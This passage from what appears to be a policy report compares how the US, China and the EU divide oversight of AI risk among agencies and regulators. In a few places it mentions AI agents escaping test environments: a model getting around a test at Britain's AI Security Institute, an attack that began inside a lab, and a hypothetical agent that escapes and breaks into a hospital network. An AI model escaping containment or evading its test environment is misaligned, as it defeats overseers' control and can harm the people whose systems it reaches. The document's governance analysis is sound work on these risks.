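If the danger was real, Commerce acted when the main system was not ready, as Landau would want a backup to do. But hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product because of a false alarm if Anthropic was right. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because the government did not publish the letter or its evidence at the time.

The agencies did cooperate on the fix. WIRED reported that CAISI's staff spent weeks working out stronger safeguards with Anthropic's engineers. Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. CAISI's team had therefore helped to end the government's biggest AI dispute of the summer, although it could not attend interagency meetings.

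### A secret framework and an informal boss

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House invited them to a briefing. A developer that wasn't invited would have had to decide whether to join the programme without being able to read its rules. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, and Gold found that people at AI companies were unsure which models it covered.

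The secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Under the order, the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that, without public rules, an administration could give its own party early access during an election campaign and deny it to the opposition. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders could not easily rule it out.

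In October the White House planned to take more direct control of CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. Three of the agency's senior officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with Commerce. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI, so joint management had evidently not worked well.

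By 8 November, the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials say in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing. Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

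An informal arrangement is bad for accountability whichever side is right. Lutnick still runs the department that employs CAISI's staff, but other people may be giving those staff instructions. If they missed a dangerous model, Congress would first have to find out who had told them what to do. The Super Intelligence Force added another coordinator.

### Was shared responsibility to blame?

The dispute is good evidence that companies did not know whom to deal with. Amazon went to Treasury while CAISI ran the tests. In June, Cairncross and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, each held technical meetings in Washington. A tech industry source told Axios that companies did not want to recreate the process "on the fly" for every new model.

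The evidence on delay is weaker. Trump signed the order only 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, and Axios attributes the earlier delay partly to preparations for the president's trip to China. Shared responsibility contributed to the secrecy, since CAISI stopped publishing while other agencies designed a new system. But an intelligence agency in sole charge might have published even less.

Personal conflicts mattered too. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A law naming one lead agency might have given them less to argue about, even if they still disliked each other.

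Politics makes the June episode particularly hard to interpret. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models, so some people suspected that the government was singling it out. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, instead blames the administration for dismissing the risks and not hiring the experts it needed. A single agency without experts, under the same president, could have acted just as erratically.

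Sagan and Ting worry that agencies which share a job will each do less of it, but in 2026 several agencies wanted to do more. They competed to test powerful models before release, work that brought access to the president and the companies. No agency seems to have competed to monitor models inside the laboratories, where the Hugging Face attack began. Competition between agencies may produce plenty of effort on the most prestigious work and very little on the rest. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to measure protection by the number of agencies involved.

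### The officials' defence

Administration officials told Gold that involving many agencies is right for a technology that affects so many industries. Some people in Washington also defend the loose approach as flexible, arguing that a formal system could soon be out of date.

The first argument is strong. Uren notes that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review models. The NSA understands hacking but is not the obvious agency to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the Energy Department's laboratories know more about such weapons. If the next alarm is about biology, a different group of officials will probably need to respond.

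Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argues in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) that the NSA needs to see the most capable hacking tools early and that Commerce should also have a role.

However, specialists from five agencies can test a model while one official decides what to do about the results. The defence also does not explain why CAISI, which had more experience testing frontier models than the three agencies in charge, had to miss their meetings. The case for flexibility is weaker, because a government can publish temporary rules and change them later.

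### What would have changed the outcome

| Problem in 2026 | A lead agency named in law | A joint testing team | A rule for settling disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies fought over who tests models | Settles most of it | Makes it less important | Sets a deadline for a decision |
| CAISI stopped publishing | Helps if the law requires publication | Little effect | Little effect |
| Commerce cut off two models on disputed evidence | Helps if Commerce must go through the lead | Gives all the agencies the same evidence | Gives the company a chance to reply |
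| Companies did not know whom to contact | Gives them one contact | Gives them one contact for tests | Little effect |

The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and a clear leadership structure. If a law had made CAISI the lead and required it to publish, White House officials could not simply have told it to stop. But the president could still have fired its director. Commerce could also have used its export powers without consulting CAISI, even though CAISI is part of the department, unless the law required it to.

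A joint testing team would have been easier to create, because the NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. The team could have tested the technique that worried Amazon and sent the same results to Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross. The agencies would lose some of the independence that makes overlap useful, because they would all miss whatever the shared test missed. The NSA and CAISI could reduce this problem if each wrote down its conclusions before comparing them. They would also need to agree on what to publish, because the NSA's secrecy rules are stricter than CAISI's.

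A rule for settling disputes would probably have made the most difference in June. It would name the person who decides, set a deadline and specify what happens if the deadline passes. As the Brennan Center points out, nobody knows what follows if the 30-day review ends before the government has finished its tests or settled a disagreement with the developer. For an urgent case like Fable's, the rule might let Commerce restrict a model at once, but require the department to show the company its evidence within a day and get an independent test within three days. A named official would then have to confirm or lift the restriction in writing.

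The president could impose most of these steps on executive agencies by order, without Congress. But an order could not give the agencies a general right to inspect models that a company keeps to itself, so addressing the risk of a model escaping during an internal test would still require a law.

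## Does naming a lead settle who is in charge? China's Cyberspace Administration

China already has something close to the lead agency that critics of the American testing dispute want. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has led the drafting of the country's binding AI rules, and companies must file their public chatbots with it. It is much less clear whether the CAC is also responsible for the risk of losing control of AI.

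### How an internet censor came to regulate AI

The CAC began in May 2011 as an office for cleaning up the internet and managing online news and propaganda. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces how it grew. In 2014 the government reorganised the office and put it in charge of online content. It also became the staff office of a Communist Party cybersecurity group led by Xi Jinping. The party upgraded that group to a commission in 2018. Laws passed between 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and personal data to the CAC's work.

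The CAC is therefore both a state regulator and a party office, or "a single institution with two nameplates". It issues rules and fines companies as a regulator, and serves the commission as a party office. The commission's chair is now Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the US and Chinese presidents met in May 2026.

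The CAC became the main AI regulator largely by writing rules before anyone else did. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes three bodies taking different approaches to governing AI in early 2022. A think tank under the industry ministry was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI", and the science ministry was promoting ethics principles and review boards. The CAC was writing enforceable rules, and its approach had the most immediate influence. Those rules now cover recommendation algorithms (which choose what people see in an app), "deep synthesis" (AI-made images, sound and video, including deepfakes), generative AI, and labels on AI-generated content.

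Each set of rules made the next one easier to write. For example, the CAC built a registry for recommendation algorithms and then used it for generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) compares such tools to scaffolding.

### What a company does before it launches a chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public. Most of the figures below come from a 2024 technical document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

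1. **Check which procedure applies.** Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people need a full filing. An app that only connects to a model somebody else has already filed needs a simpler local registration.
2. **Clean the training data.** The company filters out illegal content, and then staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items. At least 96% must be acceptable.
3. **Write the tests.** The company compiles a list of banned keywords and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse.
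4. **Run the tests.** The company, or an outside firm it hires, tries at least 1,000 of the questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the others.
5. **File twice.** The company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial CAC, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain.
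6. **Wait.** Provincial officials review the filing first and national officials second. A commercial guide from Tech Jacks Solutions puts the usual time at three to six months.
7. **Show the number.** Once the service is live, it must display the model's name and filing number.

By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the full filing and 481 apps or functions had completed the simpler registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Full filings have averaged about 26 a month since the rules took effect in August 2023.

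Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a licence, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Sheehan found that regulators had in practice treated registration more like licensing, because they could withhold their acceptance. There is little practical difference for a company that cannot launch while officials consider its filing. But Chinese companies know the pass marks, whereas American developers could not read the framework for testing their models in 2026.

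### Who holds which power

Seven bodies jointly issued the generative AI measures in July 2023. The measures require departments to supervise generative AI according to their own duties, so each keeps the field it already had. They do not put any one of the seven in charge.

| Body that signed | Its part in AI |
|---|---|
| CAC | Leads on rules, receives filings and enforces |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy across ministries |
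| Ministry of Education | Oversees AI in schools and universities |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on where the science is going and funds major projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Leads on industrial uses; its institutes test and certify AI and set industry standards |
| Ministry of Public Security | Handles law enforcement |
| National Radio and Television Administration | Oversees AI in broadcasting and online video |

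Under the measures, departments can inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms. Most penalties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. If none of those applies, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. The CAC leads in practice because of the filing system. The other six departments can supervise a chatbot, but the company has to satisfy the CAC first.

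The CAC also controls much of the technical work. It has direct authority over the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, and over TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity standards (The Diplomat, *In a League of Its Own*, 2023). Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, chairs TC260 (SESEC meeting agenda, 2026). TC260 now has a working group for AI security. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 200 organisations sent people to the group's meeting in May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards.

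The planning commission (NDRC) is the CAC's most important rival or partner, though outsiders can't easily tell which. Sheehan writes that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders were alarmed at the gap with the United States and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy. They never announced this, but since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations, and it leads the government's plan to spread AI through the economy. A data agency created under the NDRC in 2023 also took over some of the CAC's authority.

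The NDRC may now be gaining influence over AI legislation. China still has no national AI law, but at a press conference on 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, announced faster work on a comprehensive one, along with safety standards covering an AI system's whole life (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The announcement fits the Carnegie Endowment's 2023 warning that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, though it doesn't prove that the NDRC will lead the drafting.

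**The China AI Safety and Development Association** is another sign that the Cyberspace Administration's lead is incomplete. In 2024, Chinese experts worried about AI risks wanted a national AI safety institute, partly so that China could join an international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that parts of the government competed to own it. What emerged instead, in early 2025, was an association of existing organisations. It is not formally part of the government but reportedly sits under the NDRC. Some of its members do important testing, but it is unclear whether the association has any power of its own.

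**The security ministry** also has an interest in AI risks. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control them, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen was worried about what advanced American models could do to China's infrastructure, which is a different problem from a Chinese laboratory losing control of its own agents.

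American officials preparing for talks with China therefore can't rely on one counterpart. Sheehan recommends talking to the CAC about how to test frontier models, the NDRC about AI policy in general, the science ministry about AI's long-term direction, and the foreign ministry about international rules.

### Does a strong lead act fast?

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version three months later. Its standards committee, TC260, has also moved quickly. It released its first AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and ways to reduce them, in September 2024, and had a draft plan for the necessary standards four months later. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that ten days after the second edition came out in September 2025, the committee was recruiting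 organisations to write a standard for grading risks.

The CAC can also move quickly against a company. In July 2021 it opened a review of the ride-hailing firm DiDi two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange. The rules at the time did not appear to require a review of foreign listings, but about a week later the CAC proposed a rule requiring such reviews.

The CAC is not always this fast. The review of DiDi, which ended in a $1.2 billion fine, took more than a year, though the rules allowed three and a half months even for contested cases. The generative AI rules were fast partly because the CAC made concessions. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Baidu, SenseTime and others objected to the draft, and the CAC softened its main requirements in the final version. For example, companies no longer had to guarantee that training data was true and accurate, only to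 take effective steps to improve its quality.

The CAC has moved fastest on rules that it could lead and base on its existing tools. A comprehensive AI law, which needs agreement from many more bodies, has taken much longer. The cabinet put a draft on its legislative agenda in 2023, and more than three years later officials were still promising to speed up the law.

Governments can also act quickly without a strong lead. The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after launch, during a fight over who was in charge. The better argument for the CAC is that it can keep going after the first step, because the same officials and standards writers work on successive sets of rules.

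### Does a content regulator neglect loss of control?

The filing tests support this criticism. Of the 31 risks that the test questions must cover, eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers, so the list does not include loss of control. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on a later standard, also finds that the steps for preparing training data focus on content control.

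CAC-led documents do mention loss of control, and in increasing detail, but mostly where companies have no firm duty to act on it:

| Document | Status | Content on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | None |
| Technical requirements for filing, 2024 | Used in filing | Advises caution about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but sets no test |
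| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Guidance | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Guidance | Adds a principle on preventing loss of control, and proposes emergency "circuit breakers" |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint guidelines | Developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Warns about AI that improves itself, and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents |

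Guidance can still have an effect. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called Framework 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. TC260's earlier guidance on filing became a requirement for launch, so the sections on agents may also become requirements within a few years.

Recent changes to the law and to emergency planning have added less. In October 2025, China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause gives companies no new duties. A guide to AI emergencies that TC260 published the month before barely touches on frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, urges China to pass binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53.

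It is harder to show that the CAC's history caused the gap. The United States has no content regulator in charge of AI, yet it also lacks binding federal rules for models that companies use internally. Other Chinese bodies do not seem more worried than the CAC. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. The NDRC's main AI task is to get more people to use the technology, so moving the lead there from the CAC could make matters worse.

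A simpler explanation is that China's leaders care more about growth. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert in DigiChina's *Forum* calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk but says it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad.

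The CAC has also taken on problems beyond political content. For example, new rules on AI companions require parental consent for children under 14 and ban virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The same update covers a 90-page report from a major standards body that describes 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight standards.

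The CAC's past probably most affects what it can test. Officials can use a list of questions to check a chatbot's answers about politics, but not to find out whether an agent will escape when nobody is watching. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular expert testing of models' safeguards, and that coordination between fields needed to improve.

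### An escaped agent in Shanghai

Suppose an unreleased agent escapes from a test at a Shanghai laboratory and breaks into a hospital's network. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so the laboratory would have had nothing to file. The CAC would probably have known no more about the test than American officials knew about OpenAI's.

China would probably respond more strongly than the United States. Under rules in force since November 2025, the hospital would have to report a serious cyber incident within hours. CNCERT could help it, and the police could investigate. If the DiDi case is a guide, the CAC would order the laboratory to stop even if its legal basis were imperfect.

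In China, it is therefore clearer who would stop the agent than who should have noticed the danger. Requiring laboratories to file with the CAC before risky internal tests would fill part of this gap. The CAC already has a registry for such filings, but its officials would need to learn how to judge a test environment, and secretive laboratories might resist the requirement as strongly as Baidu resisted the 2023 draft.

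### What outsiders cannot see

Nearly all of these judgments rest on published documents and on what Chinese officials choose to tell foreign specialists. DigiChina found that the CAC did not publish its budget, its internal structure or the annual transparency report that Chinese government agencies must normally issue. The CAC also withheld the full DiDi decision on national security grounds. As of 2022, nobody had publicly reported a meeting of the party commission above the CAC.

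Similarly, the lists of filed chatbots show which services passed, but not how many failed, how many companies gave up, or whether officials privately asked about agents and containment. The CAC may be doing more about loss of control than the published tests suggest, or less than the frameworks suggest.

Sheehan warns that turf wars between Chinese agencies are very hard to understand from abroad, and calls parts of the guide informed speculation. China may therefore be less orderly than it looks. Americans know about the "knife fight" over testing because officials talked to reporters. If the CAC and the NDRC fought like that, foreigners might notice only a change in the order of signatures on a document.

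Outsiders can learn more about the models themselves, because many Chinese developers let anyone download them. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The result shows what the model can do, but not whether anything similar had happened inside Moonshot or whether the company had told the CAC.

### Which lessons depend on one-party rule

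Much of the CAC's strength comes from the Communist Party. It has direct access to the top leadership, and companies have little chance of defeating it in court or appealing to an opposition party. An American or British regulator that punished a company a week before writing the rule would probably lose in court. Such a regulator also could not make chatbots defend the government's political values, and few people in those countries would want it to.

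The drawback of this strength is that nobody outside the party can hold the CAC to account. If it missed a warning about an escaped agent, no independent legislature or newspaper could force it to explain why. A risk owner must answer to someone, and the CAC answers to the party's leaders, who might themselves want the failure kept quiet.

Some of the Cyberspace Administration's methods don't depend on the Communist Party's backing. A democratic regulator could keep one registry and add new duties to it, publish the pass marks for its tests, and have a standards committee revise its list of risks every year. It could also have several ministries sign the same rules, so that companies don't face a different version from each. To address loss of control, though, it would have to act earlier than China does, by requiring developers to register their most dangerous tests before running them.

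## One authority or many: evidence from Europe and cross-country comparison

The European Union is a closer comparison for other democracies than China is. The EU's 27 member states must all enforce the same law, the AI Act, but each chooses its own authorities. If one country enforces the Act better than another, differences in the law can't be the reason.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The Act divides the work into three layers, as interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a policy brief from a Berlin research institute, explains:

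- **The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.
- **National authorities** oversee AI systems with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Each state needs a market surveillance authority, which investigates complaints and punishes breaches, and a notifying authority, which approves the firms that audit high-risk systems.
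- **The European AI Board**, with one representative from each state, advises and coordinates.

The EU has given the risk of losing control of AI mostly to a single lead, the EU AI Office. A company must notify the Office when it expects a model still in training to cross the threshold for the most powerful models (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The voluntary code of practice for these models lists loss of control among the risks to assess, but gives little guidance on how to control AI agents. The differences between member states mostly concern harms from the use of AI in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine.

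The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU governments gave final approval to on 29 June 2026, expanded the EU AI Office's enforcement role. When one company makes both an AI system and the model underneath it, the Office now enforces the rules for the system too, using some of the powers that national authorities have. It would therefore handle a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while Spain's authorities would handle a similar tool that a Spanish company built on OpenAI's model.

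Even with this division, the Spanish authority may need to know how OpenAI trained the model. The Act tells it to work with the EU AI Office, but interface found no clear guidance on how the two would run a joint investigation. The EU AI Office also needs help from national authorities. It can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but it can't use force without them, for example to enter a building.

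### Enforcement so far

The EU AI Office has strong powers but few staff to use them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Just before those powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). METR, which studies a much narrower set of dangers, has about 30 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

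Pay is part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues put senior technical salaries at the Office at $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. It is also unclear where the Office will get the computing power to test frontier models.

The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). It sent its questions about escaped agents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of this work. A few months is too short to judge a regulator, but the staff numbers suggest that the criticism has some merit.

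National authorities have had much less to do. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which will make up most of their work. It moved the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028.

### Most states were late

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but only nine had officially done so by early 2026. Another ten had a draft law or a proposal, and the other eight had not formally announced anything. In August 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints.

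Of the 19 states with a design by early 2026, 17 had split market surveillance among several bodies, from two in Germany and Hungary to 14 in France. The other two had chosen a single authority. Lithuania gave the job to its communications regulator, and Poland planned a new body.

The 17 may have chosen many authorities because that was quick and cheap rather than because it works better. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024) that setting up a new agency usually takes a long time. They also warned that an existing regulator given the job might fight others over its mandate or neglect sectors it doesn't know. They preferred a "competence center", a team of computer scientists, lawyers and other specialists inside an existing authority, such as a banking or telecoms regulator.

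Splitting up the work has also caused problems. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reports that EU countries were struggling to coordinate regulators with different structures and too little capacity. Officials thought a single contact point in each country and stronger coordination from Brussels would help, but they expected no quick solution.

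### Ireland, Poland and Spain

| | Ireland | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 13 existing regulators, with a new office to coordinate them | One new commission, with other regulators on its board | Seven bodies, including a new AI agency |
| Legal basis | The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, now signed | A draft law | A 2023 decree set up the agency |
| Staff | Spread across the regulators | 70 planned by 2027 | About 30 at the agency in mid-2025 |
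| Budget | No single figure, because existing regulators absorb much of the work | About €6.2 million a year planned | No single figure, because seven bodies share the work |
| Independence | The regulators keep their existing status; the government appoints the office's board | The law protects commissioners, but their staff belong to a ministry | The agency is autonomous but attached to a ministry |
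| Latest known status | The office's board took shape in August 2026 | The bill had not reached parliament by late February 2026 | The agency is running |

**Ireland** has many authorities and a central AI Office, separate from the EU's. The president's news release, *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, announced the law behind this arrangement. The government has appointed the office's chairwoman and board, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The office will coordinate the regulators, deal with Brussels, supply technical expertise and let companies test systems under supervision. It will not police the market itself. It is therefore similar to Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but has a basis in law.

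The shared experts may be the most useful part of the Irish design. If each of the 13 regulators hired ten AI specialists, Ireland would need 130, slightly more than the staff of the EU AI Office at the end of 2025. Counts of the authorities vary. An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) counted 15 in August, perhaps because it included bodies that have duties under the Act but do not police the market.

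**Spain** created its AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. AESIA coordinates oversight and represents Spain at EU level, but the government shared market surveillance among seven bodies, including the data protection agency and the central bank. This was probably sensible, because an agency of about 30 people could hardly have learned to supervise banks. Starting early gave Spain a team with AI expertise, but responsibility for AI risks remained shared.

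Poland went furthest towards a single authority. Its Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence would supervise every AI system in the country except those under the EU AI Office. The government argued that AI specialists are scarce and that several regulators would waste money competing to hire them.

The commission would have members from the competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms regulators to make up for its lack of sector knowledge. None of these regulators knows much about hospitals or schools, where high-risk AI is also used. The finance member could warn colleagues that a rule made no sense for banks, but could not replace a staff of bank examiners. When Norway made the same examiners responsible for both banks and insurers, the loss of specialist knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency.

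The Polish draft has two other unusual features. A company could ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the Act applies to its product, which would give it more certainty than the informal advice Britain's regulators have offered. A Social Council of 9 to 15 outside experts would advise the commission, but its members would be unpaid and the commission could ignore their advice.

### How a budget dispute weakened Poland's regulator

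The Ministry of Digital Affairs first wanted the commission to have its own independent Bureau for daily enforcement. The finance ministry objected that the AI Act does not require a new agency and suggested using a unit of the digital ministry instead. It later proposed putting the commission inside the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then sent a government committee two versions of the law, one with the Bureau and one without. The committee approved the cheaper version, without the Bureau, on 12 February 2026.

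| | September 2025 plan | Late February 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Daily enforcement | An independent Bureau | A unit of the digital ministry |
| Staff by 2027 | 100 | 70 |
| Cost over ten years | 448 million zloty (€105 million) | 278 million zloty (€65 million) |

The cost fell by 38% but planned staff fell by only 30%, so the money per post fell by roughly a tenth. Some of that may be a real saving, since the unit can share the ministry's offices and IT.

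The loss of independence is harder to justify. An earlier version of the compromise let the commission's chair manage the unit's staff. The late February draft gave that power to the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. The law still guarantees that the staff act independently when they enforce the Act, but an investigator whose career depends on the ministry may hesitate to pursue a case that embarrasses it. Króliński (2026), in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, points out that the commission is supposed to oversee this ministry's policy area independently.

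The finance ministry was right that the Act allows cheaper designs. Its second suggestion resembled the competence centre that Novelli and colleagues prefer, and might have been a better compromise than the one Poland chose. The commission's staff could have shared offices and services with the telecoms regulator, which EU law already requires to be independent of ministers.

Even after the cuts, Poland's plan is fairly generous, with more than twice as many staff as AESIA had in mid-2025. The EU AI Office is also poorly placed to criticise the Polish regulator's independence, since the Office is itself a unit of the Commission. The Polish dispute is therefore better evidence of how a regulator loses independence than of how well a single authority works. The government kept the regulator's name, commissioners and legal powers, but gave up the separate staff and funding, which are less visible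 to outsiders but matter to its daily work.

### A comparison of 24 countries

The broadest recent comparison is by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using information that was public by 31 August 2026. One indicator covers both coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators. Researchers answered seven yes-or-no questions about each country:

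1. Does it have a national coordinating body or an official lead department?
2. Does that body have written duties or procedures?
3. Does a regulator have legal powers over AI?
4. Is there a national AI safety institute?
5. Has the coordinating body or lead department published any results since 2024?
6. Has the regulator published guidance, reports or enforcement decisions since 2024?
7. Have several departments issued AI rules or taken action together?

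The answers place a country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D. The top tier requires seven yeses. The rules for the other tiers produce some odd results, as these invented countries show:

| Invented country | Yes to questions | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| A council publishes its minutes, and departments have issued one joint rule, but no regulator has powers over AI | 1, 5 and 7 | A |
| A powerful regulator has fined several companies, but there is no coordinating body or official lead | 3 and 6 | B |
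| A safety institute tests models, and nobody else does anything | 4 | C |

The indicator ranks the country with the council above the country with the regulator, although only the regulator can stop anybody. If a law named the regulator as the official lead, its country would rise to tier A even if the regulator did nothing differently. The indicator therefore cannot show whether one authority works better than many, because it adds together credit for both.

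More than half of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers on this indicator. Qiao and colleagues do not calculate an overall score or rank the countries, which is wise because the tiers depend so much on these rules.

Only about a quarter of the countries reached the top two tiers for incident reporting, which requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling real incidents. About a fifth did so for controlling how companies deploy AI. At least 13 countries therefore had well-developed bodies, but only about six had well-developed incident reporting. At least seven countries had the bodies without the reporting, so a government can evidently put a body in charge long before that body can find out about incidents.

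These results measure institutions on paper and their published work, not the harm they prevented. A regulator can get a yes for publishing guidance even if every company ignores it. Countries that publish little may look worse than they are, which could matter for China, where regulators keep much of their work secret. EU law counts towards the results for France, Germany and Italy, so those results partly reflect the EU's work rather than their own. Ireland, Poland and Spain are not in the sample. The report's contributors also include companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI, though anyone can check the published criteria.

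### Size, money and existing regulators

The European comparison can so far show how fast governments act, how much they plan to spend and how independent their authorities are likely to be, but not which design best protects people. Even once the high-risk rules apply, a simple comparison of Ireland and Poland could mislead.

One reason is size, as Poland has about 37 million people and Ireland about 5.4 million. If Ireland spent as much per person as Poland plans to, its budget would be about €0.9 million a year, enough for roughly ten staff at Poland's planned cost per post. Ten people could not cover every sector, so a small country has a stronger reason to use the regulators it already has.

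Funding matters too, because a well-funded group of regulators could easily outperform a poorly funded single authority. A comparison that ignored budgets would then wrongly attribute the better results to having several regulators.

Differences in existing regulators may be the biggest complication in comparing countries. Ireland's data protection regulator, for example, has spent years supervising large technology companies that have their European headquarters in Dublin. A country with strong regulators is more likely to share the work among them, while a country with weak ones has more reason to build a new body. If the first country then did better, the reason might be that its regulators were already stronger, not that it shared the work.

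Lithuania and Latvia would make a fairer comparison. They are neighbours with small populations and similar incomes, but Lithuania chose one existing regulator while Latvia chose 13. Researchers could send similar complaints to both countries and record how long each took, how often authorities passed it on, and whether the company fixed the problem. They would also need to compare how well the regulators handled complaints before the AI Act. Since the first high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, useful results are unlikely before 2029.
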